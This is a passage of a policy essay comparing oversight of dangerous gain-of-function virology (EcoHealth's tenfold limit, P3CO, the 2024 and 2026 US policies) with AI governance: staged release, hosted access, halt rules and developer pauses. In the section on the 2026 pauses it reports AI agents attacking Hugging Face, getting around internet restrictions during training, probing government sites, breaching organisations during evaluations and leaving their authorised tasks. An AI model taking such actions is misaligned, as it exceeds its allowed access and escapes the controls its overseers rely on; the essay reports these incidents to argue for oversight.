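Training methods are the closest counterpart to the details to be withheld from the flu papers, and concealing them has the same weakness. If a developer used familiar techniques at a larger scale, competent rivals can guess most of the method. They may still lack the money and computing power to use it, which in AI is often a bigger obstacle than lack of knowledge.

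OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 shows how that barrier can fail. In February the company announced the language model, which could write fairly convincing prose, but published only a small version. It withheld the full model and the training data because it feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far. Two computer science graduates had already published their own model of the same size in August, which they built by following OpenAI's description. Like the WHO's experts, they had recognised that the methods were not new.

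Staged release had an advantage over the choice that faced *Science* and *Nature*, because a journal prints a paper once, while OpenAI could look for abuse after each stage before deciding on the next. The nine months also gave outside researchers time to study how well people and software could detect the model's writing. But GPT-2 proved fairly harmless by later standards, so its release is weak evidence about whether staging would contain a dangerous model. Each stage is also irreversible, since a developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

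Developers face a different difficulty in deciding how much to publish about dangerous capability tests. If a developer publishes its test questions, later models may learn the answers during training, as OpenAI feared with GPT-6 Astra. If it describes how a model broke into software, attackers can copy the method. But if it publishes only its conclusion, it is asking the public to trust a company with a product to sell, as Anthropic did when it explained why Mythos Preview improved so fast.

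Delaying publication works better for hacking results than for flu mutations or, in AI, instructions on making a biological weapon, because software can be fixed quickly. Security researchers commonly tell a program's maintainers about a flaw in private, give them time to fix it and then publish the details. Once most users have installed the fix, the information does little harm. There is no such quick fix for a transmissible virus or a biological weapon.

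Announcing a result without its methods also tells others that it can be achieved, a drawback the NSABB seems to have given little weight. After December 2011, every virologist knew that H5N1 could be made to spread through the air between ferrets. Likewise, a company that announces a large jump in its model's hacking ability tells competitors that such a jump is achievable, even if it discloses no methods. The announcement still seems worth making in most cases, because software companies, like health ministries, cannot prepare for a danger they have not heard of.

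### Hosted access as the missing channel

The NSABB wanted a way to share dangerous findings only with people who needed them. AI developers have something close to this in hosted access, in which the model runs on computers the developer controls, and customers send it requests over the internet and receive its answers but not its weights.

The clearest test so far is the 2026 release of Mythos Preview to Anthropic's partners in defensive security. This arrangement addresses several of the problems that the WHO's experts could not solve. A developer already has the accounts, secure connections and staff to run the service, whereas in 2012 nobody had that job. It can record what each customer asks and set different limits for different customers. It can also cut off a customer's access, whereas the withheld details of a flu paper cannot be taken back from a scientist who has read them.

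Hosted access is also more flexible than deciding whether to publish, because a developer can limit particular abilities, as OpenAI planned to do with GPT-6 Astra. No editor could have limited most readers to harmless uses of Fouchier's mutations while allowing specialists the other uses.

However, the developer controls the model much better than it controls the answers. A partner that asks for a working exploit and receives one has an ordinary file that it can lose, sell or use. The developer may find the request in its records, but possibly only after an attack. For biological weapons, the answer may be a set of instructions, in which case hosted access only moves the confidentiality problem from a journal's readers to a company's customers. Filters on the model's answers help, but they also block some of the defenders the access was meant for.

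Tu's point about Ivins applies as well. A security company has an obvious need for a model that finds flaws, but one of its employees could misuse it. A thief with an employee's password would also look legitimate, at least for a while. Monitoring gives the developer a better chance of noticing either than a journal would have had, but preventing misuse still depends heavily on the choice of partners.

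Hosted access also doesn't settle who should make that choice. In 2012 it was hard to find an organisation that the United States, the Netherlands and the countries with infected poultry would all accept. Anthropic avoided this problem by choosing its partners itself, which was quick and probably sensible in an emergency. But a hospital or foreign government that is left out has nobody to appeal to, even though it may run the same vulnerable software as the partners. The WHO's flu agreement at least recognised that countries which contribute to research have a claim on the benefits.

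Excluded organisations can still benefit indirectly, because a partner that finds a flaw can report it to whoever maintains the software. The NSABB hoped for a similar benefit when it recommended releasing the general conclusions, but the approach works better in software, where one repair protects every user who installs it. However, a small project may receive more reports than its volunteers can check, including some false alarms. Giving maintainers access would help only if they had the time and money to use it.

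Outside scientists with ordinary hosted access also cannot alter the model, so they cannot test whether more training would bring back a suppressed ability. A developer could provide a special service for this or let testers work on its premises, but it would then decide which of its own claims outsiders may check. A regulator that accepted hosted access in place of publication would have to secure its own right to test the model, including with the safeguards switched off.

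The arrangement also protects people only while the developer keeps its lead. If a rival builds a model with the same abilities and publishes the weights, people can misuse that model however carefully the developer controls access to its own. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, which gives a rough idea of the time available. Seven months is long enough to fix many software flaws, but far too short for an ordinary vaccine programme to develop and distribute a vaccine against a new virus.

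## Halting work when a result passes a limit

The United States tried to keep details of the H5N1 studies out of print after researchers had made both viruses. A stop-and-notify rule applies earlier, because it requires researchers to halt work and report as soon as a result passes a stated limit.

The rule has four parts. The first is a limit, which may be a number or a description of a dangerous result. The second is a measurement that shows when the research has passed the limit. The third is a definition of the halt, so that researchers know which work to stop and how quickly. The fourth is someone who receives the notice and has the power to decide whether the work continues, changes or ends.

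Funders need such a rule because advance review cannot cover everything. The U.S. government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) called for extra review if experts would expect a dangerous outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood". It exempted experiments in which such an outcome was possible but highly unlikely, so that reviewers could concentrate on the greatest risks. If the unlikely outcome occurred, the researcher was supposed to halt the study and report the result immediately.

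### EcoHealth Alliance and the tenfold limit

The best-known rule of this kind, a condition in a grant for coronavirus research, failed. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, received nearly $8 million from NIH between May 2014 and July 2021, according to The Intercept (2023), and used some of it to fund work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2014 the Obama administration paused gain-of-function research on influenza viruses and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS (Reason, 2025). In 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth whether its plan to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that it did not, and offered to stop if a combined virus grew much better than the original. NIH let the work proceed and made the offer a condition of the grant.

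The limit was growth more than one log (a factor of ten) above that of the original strain under the same conditions. If a modified virus exceeded it, EcoHealth had to stop its experiments with that virus and immediately notify NIAID, the NIH institute that managed the grant.

In the grant's fifth year, which ended in spring 2019, scientists in Wuhan found that mice infected with a modified virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. EcoHealth's report on that year was due in September 2019. NIH asked for it in July 2021 and received it on 3 August, according to passages from a later government audit quoted in The Daily Wire, a conservative news outlet.

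NIH saw evidence in the report that the modified virus had passed the one-log limit. In October 2021 Lawrence Tabak, NIH's principal deputy director, wrote to Congress that the result was unexpected but that EcoHealth had broken the terms of its grant by not reporting it right away. He added that the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the Covid-19 virus to have become it.

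EcoHealth rejected the finding. It said it had given NIH relevant data in the previous year's report, submitted in April 2018, and that nobody at NIH had raised a concern. It blamed the late report on NIH's online system, which it said had locked it out. It also denied that the experiment had shown "enhanced virus growth", as Fox News reported. The scientists had measured copies of the virus's genetic material rather than infectious virus, and EcoHealth said the difference between the strains had disappeared by the end of the experiment.

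The objection about measurement has some merit, because genetic material can come from virus particles that are no longer infectious. But the dispute was possible only because the condition referred to growth without specifying how or when to measure it. A limit on one property can also miss a different danger. This condition covered only growth, whereas Tabak's letter stressed that the mice had become sicker.

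In a January 2023 audit of the grants, the HHS Office of Inspector General (2023), the health department's internal watchdog, faulted both NIH and EcoHealth for failing to monitor the research effectively. NIH told the auditors that the result might have required review under the P3CO framework. *FOIA Update*, by the whistleblower support group Empower Oversight, points out that prompt notice would have led officials to consider new safety measures, but that they learned of the result only well into the pandemic. The auditors recommended closer monitoring and better reporting. GAO, the congressional audit office, has since found gaps in how NIH assesses risks.

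The health department suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024. In January 2025, more than five years after the missing report was due, it barred the organisation and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years.

EcoHealth had proposed the limit, relied on its own partner to measure the result, and decided whether the result had passed it. It also stood to lose part of its project if it decided that the limit had been reached. NIH could not easily check the measurement or the decision from Maryland, and when it later asked for the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks, EcoHealth could not supply them. A funder could rely less on the researchers' judgment by requiring the raw measurements on fixed dates, whether or not the researchers think they have passed the limit. NIH did have a fixed date for the annual report, so even staff with no knowledge of virology could have noticed in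 autumn 2019 that the report was missing.

This is one case, and the public is more likely to hear about failures. A researcher who stopped on time, told NIH and changed the experiment would probably never appear in an audit.

### The halt clauses of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) replaces the numerical limit with a judgement. If federally funded research may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, the lead scientist must halt it immediately and, within 24 hours, notify the funding agency, the institution's review committee and the institution's designated contact for such research.

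A milder clause covers research that only has the potential to become DGOF. If a project that has not been through the government's independent review begins to show this potential, the work "should be halted" while the scientist and the institution analyse its risks and inform the funder. The same wording applies to a project that has passed review if its risk later increases. Neither clause sets a deadline in hours.

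| | EcoHealth's grant condition | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Growth more than ten times that of the original strain | A listed dangerous outcome in a covered pathogen | Research that may meet the DGOF definition |
| Halt | Experiments with the virus | The study "should be halted" | Research must stop immediately |
| Notice | Immediately | Immediately | Within 24 hours |
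| Who decides what follows | NIH | The institution and the funder, and for the gravest risks the funder's department | The funder, which cannot support DGOF research |

The word "may" solves part of the problem in the EcoHealth case. A scientist who doubts that a measurement counts must still stop and report, because the duty begins with a reasonable suspicion. But this also makes the limit vaguer. Virologists can check whether one number is ten times another, but they may disagree about whether a result "could result in significant negative societal consequences", as the DGOF definition requires.

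Penalties are also heavier. An institution or a lead scientist who fails "to recognize and report unanticipated DGOF research" may lose current federal funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. Because failing to recognise the danger can be punished, a laboratory takes a risk if it avoids looking. The agency could also punish an honest scientist who misread ambiguous data as severely as one who hid a clear result, although the word "may" gives it some discretion.

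The policy makes compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, a false certification could therefore lead to a case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its loss and an insider sue on its behalf and keep a share. A junior researcher who sees a suspicious result go unreported would have a financial reason to come forward. NIH's arrangement with EcoHealth provided no such incentive.

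The threat's effect depends on the chance of getting caught, because an honest report can also cost a laboratory funding. The 2024 policy sent an unexpected result to a review, after which the work might continue under a plan to limit its risks. Under the 2026 policy, work that proves to be DGOF permanently loses federal support. Suppose the project is worth one year of a laboratory's federal funding. Reporting the result costs the laboratory that year of funding, while hiding it costs nothing unless it is discovered, in which case the laboratory loses six years' funding. A laboratory that cared only about money would report only if it thought the chance of discovery was above one in six.

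The policy does not require anyone to destroy, transfer or lock away the organism. The select agent rules still apply, so those duties hold if the organism is on the select agent list. A new virus that is not on the list could stay in the laboratory's freezer after the work stops, under whatever precautions the laboratory already uses.

### A clause that has barely operated

There was little chance to test the 2024 halt clause. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. They took 441 days, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies applied in the meantime. In June 2025, before the new policy was issued, NIH announced that it would end or suspend projects it was already funding that met the order's definition of DGOF research, and that it would not consider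 requests for exceptions.

The new policy did not end those suspensions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, keeps the flagged projects paused until NIH has its own requirements in place. In early September NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described them as paused. The new policy gave agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance. A newsletter from the law firm Jones Day (2026), dated the day of the deadline, summarises the policy without mentioning any agency guidance. This is weak evidence that none had appeared, since a short summary could easily omit it. Agencies also have until 16 January 2027 to write the penalties into their grants and contracts.

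There is no record yet of how scientists respond to the 24-hour clause. The suspensions do show what happens when the fourth part of the rule, a procedure for deciding whether work can restart, is missing. For more than a year, NIH could stop a project but had no settled way to make that decision. Some of the research may deserve to end, but the scientists had no way to find out whether theirs did.

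The clause also depends on federal funding for its force. Jones Day notes that, according to the policy itself, stopping all DGOF research would require further legislation. The largest AI developers rely mainly on private investment, so a government would need a statute, or perhaps conditions in its contracts to buy their services, to impose a similar duty on them.

### What could serve as the limit in AI

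Computing power, which the EU uses to trigger its notice requirement, would be the easiest limit to check. But it measures the size of the experiment rather than the danger of the result, so it is more useful for deciding when to test a model than when to stop work.

A limit modelled on EcoHealth's would compare a new model with its predecessor. Mythos Preview produced 181 Firefox exploits and its predecessor produced two, so it would easily have exceeded a tenfold limit. But ratios are unreliable when the starting number is so small. If the older model had failed every time, a single success by the new one would be an infinite improvement. A limit based on ratios could also miss gradual gains. Three successive models could each be nine times better than the last, making the third 729 times better than the original, without any of them exceeding the limit.

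A limit set at a fixed level of ability needs a precise test. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 20 per cent of attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If the limit is 50 per cent, the model exceeds it over ten attempts but not on a single attempt. The 89 per cent figure matters to an attacker who can try repeatedly, while a developer that wants to keep training has a reason to prefer the 20 per cent figure. Without a written definition, the two could argue as NIH and EcoHealth did. The rule would also have to specify which tools the model may use and how much help it gets from experts.

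The limit could instead be a departure from the developer's own forecast. That would fit the problem of unexpected danger most closely, but a developer could avoid a halt by forecasting very high results, so a fixed level is probably the better trigger. A forecast filed before training would still be a useful early warning, since a large miss suggests that other predictions about the model may be wrong too.

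### How often to test

A limit protects people only if someone tests the model often enough to notice when it passes the limit. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms), even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months. The three-month requirement was meant to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools, which can add ability without much extra computing.

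On this schedule, a model might pass the limit an hour after a test and then train on nearly four times as much effective compute before the next one. The developer therefore has to set the limit low enough that another fourfold increase would be unlikely to make the model dangerous. If abilities can jump suddenly, as Anderljung and colleagues describe, nobody can calculate the margin needed with much confidence, and testing more often is safer.

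The most informative tests, such as Anthropic's laboratory studies of biological risk, are too slow to trigger a halt during training. A practical rule would probably require quick automatic tests throughout training and a halt when a result passes the limit. Experts would then carry out slower assessments to decide what happens next. The quick tests would cause some false alarms, but these would do less harm than in many biology experiments. A developer can save the complete state of a training run and resume it later, while a virologist who stops halfway may lose the animals and the cultures. The developer still pays for idle computers and may fall behind a rival.

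### What to halt when the checkpoint already exists

Stopping the training run prevents the model from getting more capable, but the checkpoint that failed the test keeps every ability it had. A stored checkpoint is inert until someone runs it, as a frozen virus is until someone thaws it, but staff at an AI company may already be using the one that failed for everyday work.

A halt that covered only training would miss much of the danger. The order would also have to cover running the model with access to the internet or company systems, and using its answers to train other models, since this can pass on some of its abilities. EcoHealth's condition was similarly broad, applying to all experiments with the virus and not only the one that had given the worrying result.

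It is harder to decide whether a halt should cover testing. The developer needs more tests to learn whether the first result was right, but testing can itself be dangerous, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. A workable halt would allow tests only on an isolated network. The 2026 biology policy has no such exception for testing, so a scientist who suspects a DGOF result must stop before confirming it and leave the next step to the funder.

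An AI developer can go back to the last checkpoint that tested below the limit and continue from there with different data or methods, which a virologist usually cannot do. But as with deletion, an ability that came from general progress may well return.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work in the summer of 2026, though neither had a regulator to notify. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face earlier that month, and took steps to contain them. In early August it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

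On 18 August OpenAI announced a wider halt. It had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that the company also held back its largest planned run of this kind and started it again on 28 August. OpenAI decided on its own when to stop and when to resume.

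The next halt came within a month. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked the pause instead to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, so it again kept control of the decision.

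The September pause covered testing and everyday use as well as training, so it comes close to the broad halt that an existing checkpoint requires. Soon after, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

Anthropic's halt was narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it said it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks, with the simulated computers and tools a model needs to attempt them. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. Pausing particular environments lets the rest of the training continue, so the company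 loses less money and may find it easier to pause early, but this works only if it knows which environments are dangerous. Anthropic, too, decided for itself when to stop and restart.

Most of these pauses followed an incident rather than a test score. An agent's presence on someone else's computer is harder to explain away than an ambiguous test result, but a limit triggered by an incident takes effect only after the model has escaped. The August pause in work on Astra was closer to a stop-and-notify rule, since it came after OpenAI found that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, a threshold it had written down beforehand.

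### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, but version 3.0 of its scaling policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had written the promise itself and could remove it without anyone's permission.

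The argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may do little to protect the public. If a less careful rival is close behind, the dangerous ability arrives at about the same time anyway, and the company that paused has less money and influence to make it safer. But the new condition excuses Anthropic from pausing when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. It also requires Anthropic to judge its own lead as well as its own safeguards.

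Anthropic's pause that summer shows that a company may stop some work without the old pledge. But the known pauses were short or partial, and both companies were dealing with embarrassing incidents at the time. The pauses are poor evidence of what either company would do if an unpublicized internal test result warranted stopping its best model for six months. The flu researchers of 2012 also controlled their own moratorium, but they had much less money at stake.

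Sending the notice to an outside body would address this weakness, provided that body could decide quickly. The 2026 biology policy asks its review body to advise on a proposal within 90 days where practicable. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which means it grows by more than half in 90 days. A developer waiting that long for permission to restart could reasonably complain if its rivals had faced no similar test.

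## Reviewing work before its results are known

A stop-and-notify rule applies after someone has obtained a dangerous result. In advance review, a reviewer has only a written proposal and must judge what the work is likely to produce. Since 2012 the US government has repeatedly rewritten its test for which proposals need advance review, moving from lists of pathogens towards judgements about likely consequences.

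### From listed pathogens to anticipated results

The DURC policy of March 2012 required review of any project that used one of 15 agents and toxins and could reasonably be expected to have one of seven effects, such as making the agent more transmissible or a vaccine less effective against it. Federal agencies searched their own portfolios for such projects. A second policy, in September 2014, made universities and other research institutions responsible for checking first.

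Scientists could easily tell whether their pathogen was among the 15. If it was not, the project escaped review however dangerous the expected result.

The government tried a different approach that October, after a summer in which the CDC had several laboratory accidents and the smallpox vials turned up at NIH. It stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, and asked scientists already doing such work to pause. It also commissioned Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, to study the risks and benefits. Too little was known about how often laboratory staff make mistakes to calculate the absolute chance that an experiment would start a pandemic, so Gryphon compared the risk of working with modified viruses with the risk of working with natural ones. The NSABB drew on this study in 2016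 and concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted the P3CO framework. P3CO covered proposals "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, and had no list of pathogens. An enhanced potential pandemic pathogen was one that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent and that was likely to spread widely among people and make them seriously ill. The funding agency picked out such proposals and sent them to a committee in the health department.

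By early 2023 that committee had reviewed three projects, two of which continued the flu research of Kawaoka's and Fouchier's groups. Perhaps very few proposals met the definition, but the funding agencies may also have read it narrowly. GAO reported in January 2023 that the department had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so agencies could interpret it subjectively and inconsistently. GAO recommended that the department set a standard.

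Outsiders could not check the committee's work either. Even GAO did not get the members' names, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, an account by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know. The committee's chair, Chris Hassell, defended the secrecy by saying that NIH staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research.

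### Restricted experiments under the select agent rules

The select agent rules contain a narrower form of advance review, which covers a few restricted experiments, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it.

Smith and colleagues (2023) counted 113 requests for a decision on such experiments between 2014 and 2021. Only 20 involved a restricted experiment, and the government denied 8 of those. Anderson-Samways and Acharya, who cite the same research, say that about ten experiments were prevented. On either count, a proposal for a restricted experiment had a substantial chance of refusal.

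The other 93 requests were about experiments that did not need approval, more than four for every one that did. By contrast, P3CO's reviewers saw three projects in five years. The difference probably has something to do with who had to ask. A laboratory that carries out a restricted experiment without approval breaks the law, so it has good reason to check. Under P3CO, the funding agency made the referral, often after deciding that the science was worth paying for, and it risked little by reading the definition narrowly.

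The select agent rules also bind privately funded laboratories, which P3CO did not cover. U.S. Right to Know describes one such laboratory that voluntarily told the CDC it planned to combine the original SARS virus with the virus that causes Covid-19. GAO acknowledged that the government would not have known otherwise. In November 2021 the CDC added certain hybrids of these viruses to the select agent list.

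### "Reasonably anticipated" in three cases

The Australian mousepox experiment of 2001 shows how much the phrase depends on whose expectations count. The team did not expect its virus to kill vaccinated mice, but two other scientists in Canberra, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued the same year in *Creation of killer poxvirus could have been predicted* that earlier research had pointed to the result. A reviewer who relied on the applicants' expectations would therefore have approved the project, while one who knew the earlier research might have stopped it. P3CO would not have covered the experiment in any case, because mousepox does not infect people.

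Taken literally, a test of what experts anticipate could have let through even the H5N1 studies, the best-known case. These look much easier to judge in advance, since both groups were trying to make the virus transmissible. But a panel asked in 2010 for the probability of success might have given a low figure, because respected virologists had thought this could not be done. A sensible reviewer would have considered the aim of the experiment as well as its chance of success, but P3CO's wording did not make clear that reviewers should.

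In October 2022, scientists at Boston University described a hybrid of the original pandemic coronavirus and the Omicron variant. In their experiment, the original strain killed all the infected mice, the hybrid killed 80 per cent and Omicron killed none. The university said the work had not enhanced the virus, because the hybrid was less dangerous than the original strain. Critics compared the hybrid with Omicron and saw a large increase in danger. Both sides accepted the figures, but P3CO did not specify which strain a hybrid should be compared with.

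NIAID and the university also disagreed about who had paid. NIAID officials said they would have wanted to discuss the experiment beforehand. The university replied that it had funded the work itself and had approval from its own biosafety committee and the city's health commission. But NIH grants had helped develop some of the tools the team used. When a review requirement depends on federal funding, the same dispute can arise whenever a laboratory has several funders.

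### The 2024 policy and the order that replaced it

The 2024 policy addressed GAO's criticism by defining a "reasonably anticipated" result as one that experts would think has a non-trivial likelihood of happening, even if they are not confident that it will.

The policy also covered many more agents than the original 15. COGR, an association of research institutions, warned that their review committees could expect substantially more projects needing at least an initial evaluation. Institutions would also have had to publish their review procedures.

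Executive Order 14292 halted this plan in May 2025, before the policy took effect, and suspended federal funding for DGOF research instead. On 18 June, NIH explained to scientists in its *Implementation Update* (2025) how it would carry out the order. According to the University of Maine's summary, grant holders had 12 days, until 30 June, to search their current projects, including unfunded collaborations, for dangerous research that NIH had missed. The government took another year to turn the definition they had to apply into a full policy.

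### What the 2026 policy bars and what it sends to review

The U.S. government's July 2026 policy gives seven outcomes that can make research DGOF:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules);
2. disrupting immunity to the agent or making a vaccine less effective;
3. making the agent resistant to useful treatments, or harder to detect;
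4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent.

These resemble the seven effects in the 2012 policy. Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* traces most of them to a 2004 National Research Council report. The larger change is that the agent no longer has to be on a list. "Biological agent" now covers almost any microbe or toxin that can harm a living thing, as well as microbes that spoil food or damage equipment.

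This definition would cover much of microbiology if it did not also require that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". One example in the policy is an outbreak that fills enough hospital beds to impair the health system. Serious harm to agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment also counts under the policy, and the harm could include an information hazard, so a reviewer may have to consider what other people could do with a published paper.

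Research is DGOF, and cannot receive federal funding, if it meets that condition and "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes. "Seeks" addresses the H5N1 problem because it covers a scientist who is trying for such an outcome, even if colleagues expect failure. Wain-Hobson reads the policy as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. "Achieves" covers a surprise like the mousepox result, but only after it has happened, when the policy's halt clauses apply.

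Potential DGOF research is work that "could potentially result" in one of the outcomes, with the same serious consequences. It can receive funding after a review meant to ensure that it is not actually DGOF. The policy now uses the 2024 definition of a non-trivial likelihood to define "has the potential". Together, these definitions suggest that a project needs no special review if a dangerous outcome is highly unlikely, needs review if the likelihood is non-trivial, and cannot be funded if the risk is substantial. The policy does not put a number on any of these levels, so two experts could agree that a project had a 5 per cent chance of a dangerous outcome and still disagree about whether the government may fund it.

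Excluding unlikely outcomes keeps the workload manageable, but a dangerous result that is unlikely in any one project can be likely across many. Suppose an agency funds 200 projects, each with an independent 1 in 200 chance of producing something dangerous. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Reviewers could reasonably approve every project and still expect an accident like the mousepox one from the group.

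### The new review body

Before any decision on a project, the lead scientist states in writing whether it meets either definition. If it may, the scientist and the institution's review committee weigh its risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five members with no conflict of interest. If the funder wants to proceed, the scientist and committee write a fuller assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan must change the experiment so that no DGOF research takes place, and extra locks or protective equipment alone would not be enough.

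A new independent third-party review body then makes a recommendation, and the funder decides. This one body is to serve the whole government, with experts in fields from microbiology and vaccines to ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. It must name its members and report publicly each year on its recommendations, which would make it more open than the P3CO committee. It may also audit up to 25 per cent of scientists' statements that their work is not potentially DGOF. This addresses a weakness of P3CO, whose reviewers saw only what the funders chose to send.

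However, calling the body "third-party" is generous, because the funding agencies and other departments set it up, officials can sit on it, and its advice does not bind the agency that wants to fund the research.

The policy gave the agencies 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to establish this body. When the policy appeared, CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* described the body as not yet created. Jones Day's summary of 17 November does not mention it, and no charter or list of members seems to have become public by then. The body could still exist, since the P3CO committee also operated largely without publicity.

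The delay keeps scientists' projects on hold, because the 2025 suspension lasts until the review mechanisms exist, even if agencies have already issued their guidance. Without the review body, work that the new rules might allow stays suspended along with work they prohibit.

The policy reaches somewhat further into privately funded research than P3CO did. An institution that receives federal money for life sciences must check all its life sciences research and report once a year any DGOF or potential DGOF work that the government does not fund. Boston University could no longer keep such an experiment outside the system just by using its own money. But the policy still does not specify which parent a hybrid should be compared with.

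### Lists against risk assessment

Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the possible consequences of the research. Wain-Hobson welcomes it because lists could never cover everything biologists may come up with.

Lists still have advantages. Anderson-Samways and Acharya point out that lists are clear, require less expertise from government inspectors and help even experts avoid missing a step. They work best where people already understand the danger and how to contain it. The evidence is mixed on whether lists are easier for laboratories to game. A standard checklist leaves less ambiguity to exploit, but laboratories can also see from it what an inspector will look for.

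Lists cannot include engineered pathogens that do not exist yet. The risks of these pathogens are also hard to assess, because informed experts disagree about how dangerous a hypothetical organism would be. Proposals to make the Federal Select Agent Program more risk-based have not succeeded. Anderson-Samways and Acharya could not establish why, but suggest that inspectors may have lacked the expertise or that the CDC may have feared being blamed for a bad assessment.

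Canada uses both methods. Anyone who does potentially dangerous research on pathogens needs a government licence, even if the pathogen is newly engineered, so a laboratory making a new one can't claim that the rules don't cover it. To get the licence, the organisation has to assess its risks and explain how it will control them, from planning the research through to sharing the results. Canada also keeps a list of especially dangerous pathogens with stricter rules, so laboratories working with those pathogens know which rules apply. The licence is required no matter who funds the research, which avoids the argument over funding that followed the Boston University experiment. Anderson-Samways and Acharya think the Canadian system is better than the American one but still far from perfect.

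Scientists complain mainly that the 2026 policy is too broad. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said in a statement that the policy "broadly defines several categories of research" and that closing them off would make it harder to deal with infectious disease. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting work that helps to detect and treat illness. W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued in the *Baltimore Sun* in August 2026 that knowing how genetic changes make microbes more or less virulent is essential to dealing with pandemics. Wain-Hobson replied by challenging them to name a drug, vaccine or diagnostic test that came from *dangerous* gain-of-function research.

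That challenge does not fully answer the complaint about breadth. Scientists often adapt a human virus to infect mice so that they can test treatments, which changes the range of species it can infect. Few people would call most of this work dangerous, and the condition about serious consequences should exclude it. But a scientist has to make that judgement in writing, and a violation can lead to a loss of federal funding for up to five years. Some scientists will probably drop harmless projects to avoid that risk, and nobody will record the research they did not propose.

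RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective, transparent criteria for applying the DGOF definition. Such criteria would restore some of the predictability of a list while keeping the definition's wider coverage. They would also give the review body a basis for treating similar proposals alike, which P3CO's reviewers and funders lacked.

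### Could a reviewer judge a training run from forecasts?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an aspiration for AI and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

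Reviewing a model before training would come earlier than most existing checks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers' policies and found that they typically scheduled evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. A reviewer who has to decide before training starts must rely on a plan and a forecast, because there is no finished model to test.

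Developers can forecast some measures of a model's performance well. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described how it used much smaller models, some trained with about a thousandth of the computing power, to predict GPT-4's success rate on a set of coding problems. OpenAI also said that other abilities were still hard to predict. On one task, performance had been getting worse as models grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

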